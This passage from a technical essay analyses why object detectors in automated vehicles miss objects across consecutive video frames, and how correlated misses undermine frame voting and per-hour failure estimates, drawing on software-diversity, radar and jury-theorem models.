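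Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, measured how such shifts affect complete detectors. They made four copies of each COCO test image, offset by at most one pixel in each direction, and compared each detector's average precision on the best copy of every image with its average precision on the worst. The difference was 5.1 points for RetinaNet, 6.4 for Faster R-CNN and 8.1 for CenterNet. These are extremes, since real video would not deliver the worst copy every time. When they retrained two detectors to smooth the image features before reducing their resolution, the difference fell by about 30%, so the loss of fine detail explains part of the effect.

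Image noise doesn't seem to explain the rest. To check whether video compression caused the flips they had found between near-identical frames, Shankar and colleagues tested classifiers trained on images with added noise, blur or compression artefacts. Accuracy still fell by 15.6 percentage points on the worst neighbouring frame, compared with 15.0 without this training.

Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*, traced many one-frame misses to the anchor boxes, each of which handles objects of roughly its own size and position. As a pedestrian comes closer, her image outgrows one anchor and a larger one takes over. Training usually treats an anchor as a correct answer if its overlap with the hand-drawn box is more than 0.5, the same limit that benchmarks use to score detections, so a tiny change in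 overlap can switch an anchor from right to wrong. Hosoya and colleagues suspected that this abrupt limit teaches both anchors to give low scores around the handover, which makes the best available score dip.

To test this, they ran two versions of the SSD detector and one of M2Det on 73 videos with 8,140 frames. They looked for frames in which an object's score fell by at least a tenth to below 0.6, while the frames before and after scored at least 0.5. Between 3% and 5% of frames qualified. They set aside those with a visible cause, such as motion blur, occlusion or a cluttered background. They then enlarged, shrank, stretched and shifted each remaining image in small steps, which moved the object across the boundary between anchors. If the score dipped where one anchor took over from the next, they attributed the miss to the boundary.

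| | SSD (VGG16) | SSD (ResNet50) | M2Det |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-frame misses | 367 | 333 | 264 |
| Visible cause | 262 | 239 | 160 |
| Anchor boundary | 73 | 61 | 75 |
| Unexplained | 32 | 33 | 29 |
| Anchor boundary, after retraining | 11 | 14 | 19 |

Anchor boundaries accounted for 18% to 28% of all one-frame misses, and for about two thirds of those without a visible cause. Hosoya and colleagues retrained with the abrupt limit replaced by a weight that rises gradually between overlaps of 0.4 and 0.6. Most of the boundary cases disappeared, and average precision stayed about the same or improved slightly. The retraining is better evidence than the sorting, which relied partly on visual judgement, because it changed the suspected cause and the effect largely went away. Misses with a visible cause also became rarer, which the researchers could not explain.

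Some of these "misses" were only drops in score. A score of 0.55 counted as a miss, although a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still have reported the object. The definition also excludes misses longer than one frame, but the three safety-relevant misses that Oboril and colleagues found in 25,200 lidar frames lasted 17 frames in total. Anchors can't be the only source of brief errors, because CenterNet has no anchors and reacted most strongly to the one-pixel shifts.

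Flicker also occurs in models that label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) tested three such models on drone video and found that 16% to 29% of pixels changed label from one sampled frame to the next. In a separate comparison over five scenes, correcting for the camera's movement lowered one model's average only from 30% to 26%. Stable output isn't necessarily correct. A system that gives a sign the same wrong label in every frame scores 100% on the consistency measure in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic sign recognition.

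### Frame rate and distance

Errors at anchor boundaries are brief because an object's image usually keeps changing in size or position. If a car approaches a stationary object at speed $v$ and distance $D$, and its camera takes $f$ frames a second, the image grows between frames by a fraction of roughly

$$\frac{v}{fD}$$

At 50 km/h, this gives:

| Distance | Growth per frame at 10 frames a second | At 30 frames a second |
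|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 50 m | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20 m | 6.9% | 2.3% |

Suppose a detector's score for a pedestrian falls below the threshold while she is between 50 and 45 metres away. The car covers those five metres in 0.36 seconds, which is about four frames at 10 frames a second and eleven at 30. Tripling the frame rate therefore triples the number of misses along with the number of looks. A higher rate helps against errors that last only a few hundredths of a second, such as those from sensor noise. But if engineers kept a ten-frame vote at 30 frames a second, the vote would cover a third of a second instead of a full second, and the detector could miss the pedestrian in all ten frames.

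The same boundary error could last much longer if the car were following a truck at a constant distance, because the truck's image would hardly change in size. The score might stay low until either vehicle changed speed.

No published work seems to measure how the correlation between errors changes with frame rate, but a good deal of indirect evidence suggests that neighbouring frames carry much the same information. Shankar and colleagues' reviewers accepted 81% of frame pairs up to about 0.3 seconds apart as similar. Developers regularly thin out recordings before training on them. *Distant Vehicle Detection Using Radar and Vision* (2019) does so because consecutive frames are highly correlated and using them all brings diminishing returns, and *Less is More* (2023) does the same with lidar sweeps. *BLUE* (2026) studied a driving model that also processes language and found that its internal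 states are almost identical from frame to frame while the car waits at a red light.

*TRIM* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It describes a monitor that looks for signs of failure in a detector's internal activity, and compares windows of one to eight frames. Any window of two or more frames did better than a single frame, but between two and eight frames, the monitor's overall ability to rank failures above correct results changed by no more than 0.005 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Longer windows helped somewhat more when the monitor had to catch 95% of failures, where the false alarm rate fell from 82.6% with one frame to a still very high 77.4% with eight.

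Driving towards an object changes the view much more than waiting for the next frame does. The object becomes larger and sharper, and the car may see it from a different side. *Failing to Learn* (2017) shows the value of a second viewpoint. It used two methods to look for a detector's errors in video game footage. One searched for inconsistencies over time and flagged 13,205 suspected errors. The other compared two side-by-side cameras and flagged 8,572, including 5,935 that the first method had not flagged. Many of those were presumably errors that the detector repeated from frame to frame.

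When the view changes because the car has driven closer, the car has less distance left to brake. The formula that Vassilev and colleagues used gives a stopping distance of 26 metres for a car travelling at 48 km/h on a dry road, so a miss that ends 20 metres from a stop sign ends too late for the car to stop at the sign.

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated this problem on a motorway. When the car failed to detect the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, emergency braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of simulation runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as newly detected. Reporting only the average number of consecutive missed frames would not have revealed this danger.

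### Do detectors with memory shorten misses?

Most detectors still process each frame separately. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), an overview of recent YOLO versions, lists memory across frames as a direction for future work. Detectors that already have such memory reuse image features or a list of likely objects from earlier frames.

On ordinary recordings, using earlier frames improves accuracy. *ForeSight* (2025), a multi-camera detector that also predicts movement, reached an average precision of 0.361 without history, 0.419 with one earlier frame and 0.466 with four. Doubling the history to eight frames added only 0.001. In *OnlineBEV* (2025), updating one stored memory at every frame was better than combining separate frames, unless 17 frames were combined.

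Memory can also preserve errors. BEVFormer, which combines images from several cameras into a map seen from above, carries its map features forward and updates them with each frame. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness* fed it a series of corrupted images and measured how far its features differed from those for clean images. The error accumulated in memory and grew from frame to frame, but it stayed smaller than when the model used no history. *RoboBEV* (2023), an earlier version of the same work, conjectures that detectors with a fixed window of past frames avoid this build-up. When cameras failed or frames were missing, some detectors with memory did no better than those without it, though the most robust detectors all had memory.

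Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, tested ways for a detector to use past frames when the current images are corrupted. They scored the overlap between predicted and true vehicle areas from 0 to 100. A single frame scored 15.5, and two common ways of mixing past and current features scored 20.2 and 22.3. Ignoring the current images and predicting the scene from past frames and the car's own movement scored highest, at 30.1.

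Prediction from earlier frames alone would not help detect the pedestrian behind the van, who appears in none of them. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that prediction can't anticipate a vehicle that suddenly enters the scene, so their complete method also compares the prediction with the current images and adds what it can recover from those images. This kind of memory should shorten a run of misses that interrupts a series of good detections. There is less reason to expect it to shorten the first run of misses in an encounter, and none of these studies measured runs of misses directly.

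Software that runs after detection can also prolong a brief miss. *Albireo* (2026), a system for video detection on small computers, describes how a tracker may delete an object after one missed frame and then require several new detections before reporting it again, so a one-frame error removes the object from the output for several frames. *Albireo* therefore keeps an object that was recently detected with high confidence for up to two frames without a new detection. In trials, keeping objects for five or eight frames reduced accuracy because boxes remained where the objects had been.

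### Do many viewpoints defeat adversarial patterns?

An adversarial pattern is a marking designed to make a neural network misread an object. If it stays on the object, it can cause an error in every frame, unless changes in viewing distance and angle stop it from working. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether such changes do.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, photographed such patterns from different distances and angles, and a network classified most of the pictures correctly. They concluded that a moving car would misread a stop sign only within a small range of distances. They argued that the problem might have little practical impact if nobody could make a pattern that worked in most viewing conditions.

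*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) reported road-sign patterns that worked across widely varying distances and angles in laboratory and drive-by tests. It warned developers not to rely on natural variation as a defence. These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, who tested the patterns available to them and left open the possibility of better ones, which this study demonstrated.

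If a pattern works only over a five-metre stretch of road, it spoils about four frames out of ten at 50 km/h, and a vote that needs three detections still succeeds. If it works over the whole approach, extra frames don't help. Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, reach a similar conclusion about trackers. A tracker bridges short gaps, so a pattern must fool the detector for several frames in a row to have much effect. That is harder, though strong patterns can still do it.

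More recent tests don't necessarily cover a realistic approach to a sign. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) used signs printed on A4 paper, much smaller than real ones, and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, either straight on or from 15 degrees to the side. A stop sign 75 centimetres across would look the same size from roughly two to five metres away, which is too close for a car at town speed to stop.

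## How much does correlation weaken a vote?

A detector that misses the pedestrian in 10% of frames could miss her in all ten frames as rarely as once in 10 billion encounters or as often as once in ten. Where a real detector falls in this range depends on why its errors persist.

The causes described above suggest three models. Objects may differ in difficulty, misses may come in runs, or the detector may be unable to find some objects at all. The calculations below use a per-frame miss rate of 10% for all three models.

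### Objects that differ in difficulty

Assume that frames are independent for any one object, but that some objects are harder to detect than others. The detector misses an object of difficulty $\theta$ in all $n$ frames with probability $\theta^n$. For an object picked at random, the probability is the average of this over all objects:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ missed}) = E[\theta^n] \ge (E[\theta])^n = p^n$$

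$E$ is the average. The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality because the curve $\theta^n$ bends upwards, so the average of two points on it lies above the curve.

For example, suppose the detector never misses pedestrians in the easy half and misses each pedestrian in the hard half in 20% of frames. The average miss rate is still 10%. Ten misses in a row are impossible for the easy half and have a probability of about 1 in 10 million for the hard half. The overall probability is therefore about 1 in 20 million, which is 512 times the probability under independence. The easy half can't compensate for the hard half, because ten misses in a row were already so unlikely at $\theta = 0.1$ that reducing the miss rate to zero gains almost nothing.

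A more realistic model has a continuous range of difficulties. Statisticians often use the beta distribution for this. Its two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, determine the mean, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the correlation between any two frames of the same object, called the intraclass correlation:

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta+1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 3.6$, the mean is 0.1 and the correlation is 0.2. About two thirds of objects are then easier than average, and the detector misses 2.3% of objects more often than it finds them. The probability of ten misses is

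$$E[\theta^{10}] = \prod_{k=0}^{9}\frac{\alpha+k}{\alpha+\beta+k} = 0.1 \times 0.28 \times 0.4 \times \dots \times 0.72 \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-4}$$

This is 1 in 2,600, or about four million times the probability under independence. Each factor is the probability of another miss after $k$ misses. It starts at 10%, rises to 28% after one miss and reaches 72% after nine. It rises because a long series of misses is evidence that the object is hard to detect, not because the detector changes during the encounter.

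Much weaker correlations also matter. With the same mean miss rate and a correlation of 0.05, ten misses occur in one of every 1.5 million encounters. Even a correlation of 0.01, which could easily go undetected in a test, makes ten misses 22 times as likely as they would be if misses were independent.

Sorting the objects into classes solves only part of the problem. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 5% of frames by day and 30% by night, and a fifth of encounters happen at night. The overall miss rate is again 10%. If an engineer assumes that misses are independent within each condition, the probability of ten misses is about 1 in 850,000. This is more cautious than 1 in 10 billion but still too optimistic, because pedestrians at night also differ from each other.

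In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) do the same calculation for a system that runs two versions of a program. They recommend that regulators treat the result as an upper limit on the reliability a developer can claim, since the true failure probability is likely to be higher than calculated.

### Misses that come in runs

Now assume that all objects are equally difficult, but that a miss makes another miss more likely. This is the Markov chain that Piazzoni and colleagues fitted to their data. The detector misses the object in the first frame with probability $p$ and then fails to recover nine times:

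$$P(\text{all } n \text{ missed}) = p\,(1-r)^{n-1}$$

For a recovery probability of 0.2, the probability of missing a pedestrian in all ten frames is $0.1 \times 0.8^9$, or about 0.013. The detector therefore misses one pedestrian in 75 for the whole second, or about one per working day if it encounters ten such pedestrians an hour. The ten frames reduce misses slightly less than two independent frames would. Misses in this model last only five frames on average, compared with up to 50 in the lidar measurements.

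The formula may still underestimate the detector's errors, because it assumes that detection is no worse in the first frame of an encounter than in any other. In the recordings that Mao and colleagues studied, objects tended to be smaller and harder to detect at first. If the detector missed half of all pedestrians in their first frame and then recovered as before, it would miss one in 15 throughout.

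Raising the frame rate from 10 to 30 frames a second would help very little. If misses last the same time in seconds, the probability falls from 1 in 75 to about 1 in 90. If misses were independent between frames, the same change would lower it from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-30}$.

Control software has a similar problem because it reads its sensors and calculates a response many times a second. Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues point out in *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software* that the controlled system can usually tolerate short bursts of errors, so failure has to be defined over a series of executions. They expect errors in successive executions to be positively correlated, partly because the physical quantities that the software reads follow a continuous path. *Dependability models for iterative software considering correlation between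 successive inputs* calls the usual assumption of independence "often false".

Littlewood and colleagues know of no simple way to estimate this correlation. For practical purposes, they prefer to treat a long stretch of operation, such as an entire flight, as a single trial. The equivalent for a vehicle would be to treat each encounter, rather than each frame, as a trial.

### Objects that the detector never finds

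Finally, suppose the detector never finds 2% of objects, perhaps because its training data contained nothing like them. To keep the overall miss rate at 10%, it must miss the other 98% in about 8.2% of frames. If those misses are independent,

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ missed}) = 0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.082^n$$

The second term falls quickly. After five frames the total is 0.020004, and more frames cannot bring it below 0.02. "Never" here means only for the length of the encounter, so a pedestrian who is in view for one second counts towards the 2% even if the detector would have found her after three.

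The correlation between two frames of the same object is 0.18 in this model, slightly lower than the 0.2 in the beta example, but ten misses in a row are about 50 times as likely as in that example. Two detectors with the same miss rate and nearly the same correlation can therefore differ greatly in how often they miss an object in every frame.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, raised a related objection to an earlier model of programs that fail together. The probability of a joint failure likely varies from input to input, and they doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture this variation.

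### What more frames achieve

The models also differ in how quickly extra frames help. The table shows the probability that the detector misses the object in every frame.

| Frames | Independent | Difficulty varies ($\rho = 0.2$) | Misses in runs ($r = 0.2$) | 2% never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 50 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 75 | 1 in 50 |
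| 20 | 1 in $10^{20}$ | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 690 | 1 in 50 |
| 50 | 1 in $10^{50}$ | 1 in 540,000 | 1 in 560,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 100 | 1 in $10^{100}$ | 1 in 6.2 million | 1 in 39 billion | 1 in 50 |

When misses come in runs, the probability falls geometrically. Each extra frame multiplies it by 0.8, so every ten extra frames make it about nine times smaller. When difficulty follows the beta distribution, the probability falls polynomially, roughly as

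$$E[\theta^n] \approx 2.7\,n^{-3.6}$$

for large $n$. Making it about twelve times smaller then requires twice as many frames, however many there already are. The easy objects drop out early, and further frames work on an increasingly difficult remainder.

The two columns cross at about 50 frames, or five seconds at ten frames a second. For a pedestrian in view for one second, the length of miss runs matters more. On a motorway, where a stationary truck may be in view for ten seconds, runs of five frames are harmless and the risk comes from trucks that are hard or impossible for the detector to find.

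In practice, the causes occur together. If the detector never finds 2% of objects and its misses on the rest come in runs with $r = 0.2$, it misses one object in 33 in all ten frames.

An engineer with labelled sequences could tell the models apart by calculating how often another miss follows a run of a given length:

| Misses so far | Independent | Difficulty varies | Misses in runs | 2% never found |
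|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 28% | 80% | 27% |
| 2 | 10% | 40% | 80% | 77% |
| 3 | 10% | 49% | 80% | 98% |
| 9 | 10% | 72% | 80% | almost 100% |

If the percentage stays constant as runs get longer, a single recovery probability is enough. If it rises, some objects are harder than others, as Mao and colleagues' longest delays suggest.

### Voting by majority

So far, one detection has been enough to recognise the pedestrian. Correlation does more harm when more detections are required. The next table gives the probability of failing to recognise the pedestrian under each of three voting rules.

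| Model | 1 detection in 10 frames | 3 in 10 | 6 in 11 (majority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 3,400 |
| Difficulty varies | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 180 | 1 in 28 |
| Misses in runs | 1 in 75 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 14 |
| 2% never found | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |

When misses come in runs of five frames, the three-in-ten vote makes failure only about three times rarer than in a single frame, though it works very well when misses are independent. A majority vote over eleven frames helps little, failing 7% of the time compared with 10% for a single frame.

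Voting can even do harm. Suppose 5% of objects have a difficulty of 0.8 and the rest have a difficulty of about 0.063, so the average is again 0.1. Most frames of a hard object are wrong, so voting makes the wrong answer more likely than it would be with a single frame.

| Frames in the vote | Misses hard objects | Misses other objects | Misses overall | If every object had $\theta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
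| 1 | 80% | 6.3% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 1.1% | 5.57% | 2.8% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 0.05% | 4.88% | 0.27% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 0.002% | 4.94% | 0.03% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The overall miss rate halves at first, because the vote corrects nearly all the misses of easy objects. It is lowest with seven frames and then rises, because further frames only make the vote less likely to detect a hard object by chance. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their examples, where the best number of program versions also happened to be seven.

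They also derived the limit that a majority vote approaches as the number of votes grows:

$$P(\text{vote fails}) \to P(\theta > \tfrac12) + \tfrac12\,P(\theta = \tfrac12)$$

As the number of frames grows, the failure rate of a majority vote approaches the share of objects with a difficulty above one half, plus half the share exactly at one half. For the beta distribution above, this limit is 2.3%. If one detection were enough, the failure rate for the same objects would approach zero, because even an object with a difficulty of 0.9 would eventually be detected.

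Lowering the threshold moves the limit. With enough frames, a rule that requires detections in 30% of them will miss only objects whose difficulty is above 0.7. But a lower threshold also lets through more false alarms, and they persist too. Suppose the detector reports a phantom in 1% of frames, averaged over all empty spots, but 0.5% of those spots resemble a pedestrian and produce a phantom in 80% of frames. A rule that requires detections in three of ten frames then accepts a phantom at 1 spot in 200, compared with 1 in 8,800 if errors were independent between frames.

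An average miss rate far below one half doesn't guarantee that voting helps. If 15% of objects had a difficulty of 0.6 and the rest about 0.012, a single frame would miss 10% of objects, but a majority vote over very many frames would miss 15%. Eckhardt and Lee show that it is sufficient for an improvement on average if the distribution of difficulty puts at least as much weight on any range below one half as on its mirror image above one half. This condition holds whenever no object has a difficulty above one half.

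This also changes how much improving a detector helps. Under independence, halving the miss rate made ten misses about a thousand times rarer. In the example with 5% hard objects, suppose retraining lowers the difficulty of the other 95% from 0.063 to 0.01 and leaves the hard objects unchanged. The miss rate again falls by half, to about 5%. But the majority of eleven still fails for 4.9% of objects, because voting already corrected the errors that retraining removed.

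*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in debugging, which makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions with faults that are more alike.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The formulas above for varying difficulty come from Eckhardt and Lee's analysis of a method for making software more reliable. Separate teams write a program to the same specification, every version runs on every input, and the majority decides the output. Eckhardt and Lee defined $\theta$ for each input as the proportion of all the programs such teams might write that would fail on it. Here, objects replace inputs and frames replace program versions.

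They proved that the versions fail independently only if $\theta$ is the same for practically every input, so a low $\theta$ isn't enough. In their illustration, each of two coins lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

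The difference is much larger for rare failures. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input defeats more than 10% of versions. If versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but when some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent these distributions because nobody had yet collected the data.

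In a well-known experiment described by Littlewood and colleagues, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Voting still helped, as the average three-version system was about ten times as reliable as the average single version. However, some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of any one system.

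Littlewood and colleagues also give a numerical example in which an average version fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together about 0.003% of the time, but in the example they do so 0.37% of the time. Once one version has failed, the other has a 64% chance of failing, because the input is probably difficult.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. If methods A and B have difficulties $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, then

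$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if both methods tend to fail on the same inputs. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other, and the pair then does better than two independent methods would. Two frames from the same detector share a single $\theta$, so the covariance becomes the variance of $\theta$. Because a variance can't be negative, repeating the same method in this model can do no better than using independent ones.

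Better results require a second method with different weaknesses. Littlewood and Miller showed that this is possible in theory, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming it in a real application. They also note that a best-of-three majority vote can be worse when the system is built with different methods than with a single method, even if all the methods are equally reliable on average.

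The analogy overstates the benefit of repeated frames. Eckhardt and Lee assume that teams work separately, so for any given input, their versions fail independently. Successive frames aren't separate in this way, so even for a single object, misses will tend to occur in consecutive frames.

Running the same program again on slightly different data is a closer comparison. Littlewood and colleagues report an experiment by Paul Ammann and John Knight that did this with the versions from the earlier study. When an input had caused a failure, a slightly altered input caused another with a probability between 0 and 99%, depending on the fault. Like the detector errors described above, some failures disappeared after the slightest change and others almost always persisted.

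### Radar targets that fade

Radar engineers faced error persistence well before anyone voted on camera frames. A search radar sends a series of pulses as its beam passes over an aircraft, and the strength of the echo varies. *Detection Based on Multiple Observations* explains that an aircraft has several strongly reflecting surfaces, whose echoes combine differently as the aircraft turns or moves. A small change in orientation can make the total echo much stronger or weaker.

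Swerling (1954), in *Probability of Detection for Fluctuating Targets*, calculated how this affects detection. His four models combine two statistical distributions of echo strength with two speeds of fluctuation. In the slow models, the strength of the aircraft's echo stays constant during each pass of the beam and changes between passes, while in the fast models it changes from pulse to pulse.

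In one of the two distributions, the echo's power falls below a tenth of its average 9.5% of the time, close to the 10% in the pedestrian example. If the fluctuation is fast, all ten pulses in a pass are this weak about once in 16 billion passes, but if it is slow, all ten are this weak in 9.5% of passes, because when one pulse is weak the other nine are too.

Swerling also found that fluctuation lowers the probability of detection at short range but raises it at long range. Close to the radar, a steady target is nearly always detectable, and fluctuation makes its echo fade occasionally. Far away, a steady echo is nearly always too weak to detect, while a fluctuating one is sometimes strong enough.

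The same applies to a detector voting on a distant pedestrian. Suppose it misses distant pedestrians in 80% of frames. If they are all equally difficult, a majority vote over eleven frames recognises only 1.2% of them. If instead a quarter of them have a miss rate of 20% and the detector never finds the rest, the average is the same but the vote recognises about 25%. Correlation therefore helps a vote that would usually be wrong, although it harms one that would usually be right. The benefit matters little for safety, because a car shouldn't depend on a detector whose vote would usually be wrong.

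Cameras probably lie between Swerling's slow and fast models, since neighbouring frames are similar but not identical. *More on Detection of Fluctuating Targets* (Swerling, 1965) later extended the analysis to any pattern of correlation between pulses, but this method is harder to apply to a neural network. Radar engineers can use the physics of reflection to model reasonably well how an echo varies, and a weak echo becomes stronger once the aircraft turns. No comparable model predicts how a network's confidence will change as a pedestrian moves, and nothing guarantees that it will ever rise above the threshold. Radars also usually add up the strength of the echoes before deciding, which preserves more information than voting on separate yes-or-no answers.

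### Juries that make the same mistake

The oldest version of the argument for voting is a theorem about juries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* credits it to the French mathematician Condorcet, who published it in 1785. If jurors decide independently and each is right with the same probability, above one half, the majority of a jury of three or more is right more often than a single juror. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1.

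Correlated votes weaken this result in ways that the jurors' average competence doesn't reveal. Kaniovski (2008) showed that enlarging a jury with positively correlated votes can make its decisions worse up to a certain size and better beyond it. Voting over three frames, for example, can be worse than using one. Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian in all three frames in 83% of encounters, misses her in one frame in 5%, in two frames in 11% and in all three in 1%. The miss rate per frame is 10%, but the majority vote fails in 12% of encounters because most of the misses come in pairs, and two misses outvote one detection.

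Kaniovski also found a family of distributions for which correlation has no effect on the jury's competence. Because the effect of correlation varies with the distribution, he calculated the best and worst results possible for a given competence and dependence. The worst case is the relevant one for a safety engineer who knows only the miss rate and the correlation.

A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti shows how general the difficulty model is. If the order of an infinite series of yes-or-no results does not affect their probabilities, the series behaves as if someone first drew a value of $\theta$ at random and then produced each result independently with that probability. Ladha (1991), in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem in Light of de Finetti's Theorem*, connected this with majority votes by correlated jurors. Ignoring the order is reasonable for a jury, since it seldom matters how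 the jurors are numbered.

Video frames come in order, and frame 4 resembles frame 5 more than it resembles frame 10, so a model based only on $\theta$ leaves out runs of consecutive errors. Each additional frame also goes to the same network, with the same gaps in its training, whereas an additional juror is a different person who may notice what the others overlooked.

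## How does a per-frame error rate become a failure rate per hour?

The formulas above give the probability that a detector misses a pedestrian for an entire encounter, but safety engineers set their targets in failures per hour. The conversion takes a single multiplication, though multiplying the wrong quantities can make the result many orders of magnitude too high or too low.

Suppose a car has 20 encounters an hour in which it must detect a pedestrian. Each encounter has a critical window of ten frames, and harm occurs only if the detector misses the pedestrian in all ten. The detector misses pedestrians in 1% of frames.

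Counting every missed frame as a failure overstates the failure rate, because a single failure takes ten missed frames. The car records 200 critical frames an hour and the detector misses the pedestrian in 1% of them. That is two missed frames an hour, whereas two failures an hour would take twenty.

The opposite mistake is to multiply the per-frame error rates as if the errors were independent. Ten misses in a row then have a probability of $10^{-20}$, and 20 encounters an hour give $2 \times 10^{-19}$ failures an hour, or one failure in about 40,000 times the age of the universe.

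If misses come in runs and the recovery probability is 0.2, the Markov chain gives a failure probability of $0.01 \times 0.8^9$, or about 0.0013, per encounter. That is 0.027 failures an hour, or one every 37 hours. The table covers the same detector under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Failures per hour | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Every missed frame is a failure | 2 | 30 minutes |
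| Every miss lasts the whole window | 0.2 | 5 hours |
| Misses in runs, $r = 0.05$ | 0.13 | 8 hours |
| Misses in runs, $r = 0.2$ | 0.027 | 37 hours |
| 1 object in 1,000 never found, other misses independent | 0.02 | 50 hours |
| Misses in runs, $r = 0.5$ | 0.0004 | 2,560 hours |
| Independent misses | $2 \times 10^{-19}$ | $5 \times 10^{18}$ hours |

The failure rate can't exceed 0.2 per hour, however errors persist, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in all ten frames must miss her in the first, which happens in 1% of encounters. Counting frames therefore overstates the failure rate at least tenfold here. Multiplying the per-frame error rates can understate it, with no similar limit on how far.

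### The general form

The expected number of failures in an hour is the number of encounters times the average probability of failure in one encounter:

$$\lambda_{\text{fail}} = \lambda_{\text{enc}} \times P(\text{a miss run covers the critical window})$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{enc}}$ is the number of encounters per hour. For misses in runs, the formula becomes $\lambda_{\text{enc}}\,p\,(1-r)^{n-1}$, and for objects that differ in difficulty it becomes $\lambda_{\text{enc}}\,E[\theta^n]$. These formulas hold even if failures in different encounters are correlated, because expected values add either way. An average of one failure in 37 hours may therefore mean several on one foggy night and then none for weeks.

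Critical windows vary in length, and using the average length gives too low a rate. If half the windows in the example last 5 frames and half last 15, the average is still 10, but the rate rises from 0.027 to 0.045 per hour. Nearly all the failures then happen in the short windows, so a test that consists mostly of long, easy approaches will provide little evidence about those failures.

Counting frames also gives a misleading result when the frame rate changes. If engineers replace a camera that delivers 10 frames a second with one that delivers 30, the calculated failure rate rises from 2 to 6 an hour. But when misses come in runs, the higher frame rate makes failures slightly rarer, as the earlier comparison of the two frame rates showed.

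In the formula for runs, halving the miss rate $p$ halves the failure rate. Raising the recovery probability from 0.2 to 0.8 while leaving $p$ at 1% makes failures $4^9$, or about 262,000, times rarer. The rate would then be $10^{-7}$ per hour, which is the stricter of the two targets given earlier for an automated vehicle. But this holds only if the detector recovers with that probability from every miss. If one object in 200 million is never detected, then at 20 encounters an hour such objects alone cause failures at the target rate.

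Not every failure of this kind ends in a collision, since the pedestrian may jump back or the car may already be turning. The collision rate is therefore the failure rate multiplied by the probability of a collision when the detector misses the object throughout the window. Published models differ widely in how they treat this probability.

### Seventeen frames or three misses

The model by Oboril and colleagues, who worked at Intel and Mobileye, multiplies the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error would cause a collision:

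$$\lambda = \lambda_p \times p_S$$

They applied it to a car following others on a motorway. They counted the situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the car was closing fast enough that it could hit that vehicle within five seconds. They worked out how much of the time the situation was dangerous from HighD's drone footage of German motorways.

| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation |
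|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

The weighted average is 0.199. (The paper also gives it as 0.176 at one point, which is the value for the middle row, but its results use 0.199.)

To estimate $\lambda_p$, they ran the PointPillars lidar detector on 25,200 frames of the Lyft recordings, or 1.4 hours of driving. They counted only severe misses, meaning those that could lead to a crash with serious or fatal injuries. Because the recordings lack detailed speeds for other vehicles, they assumed the worst case, in which the vehicle ahead is stationary and the car is driving at the speed limit. They found three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total.

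They then divided 17 by the driving time to get an error rate of 12.1, which the paper gives as per second. The unit must be per hour, because the mean time between collisions they derive from this rate is 1,523 seconds. At 12.1 errors per second, it would be less than half a second.

The per-frame error rate counts a miss once for every frame it lasts. Counting each miss only once gives three misses in 1.4 hours, or about 2.1 an hour.

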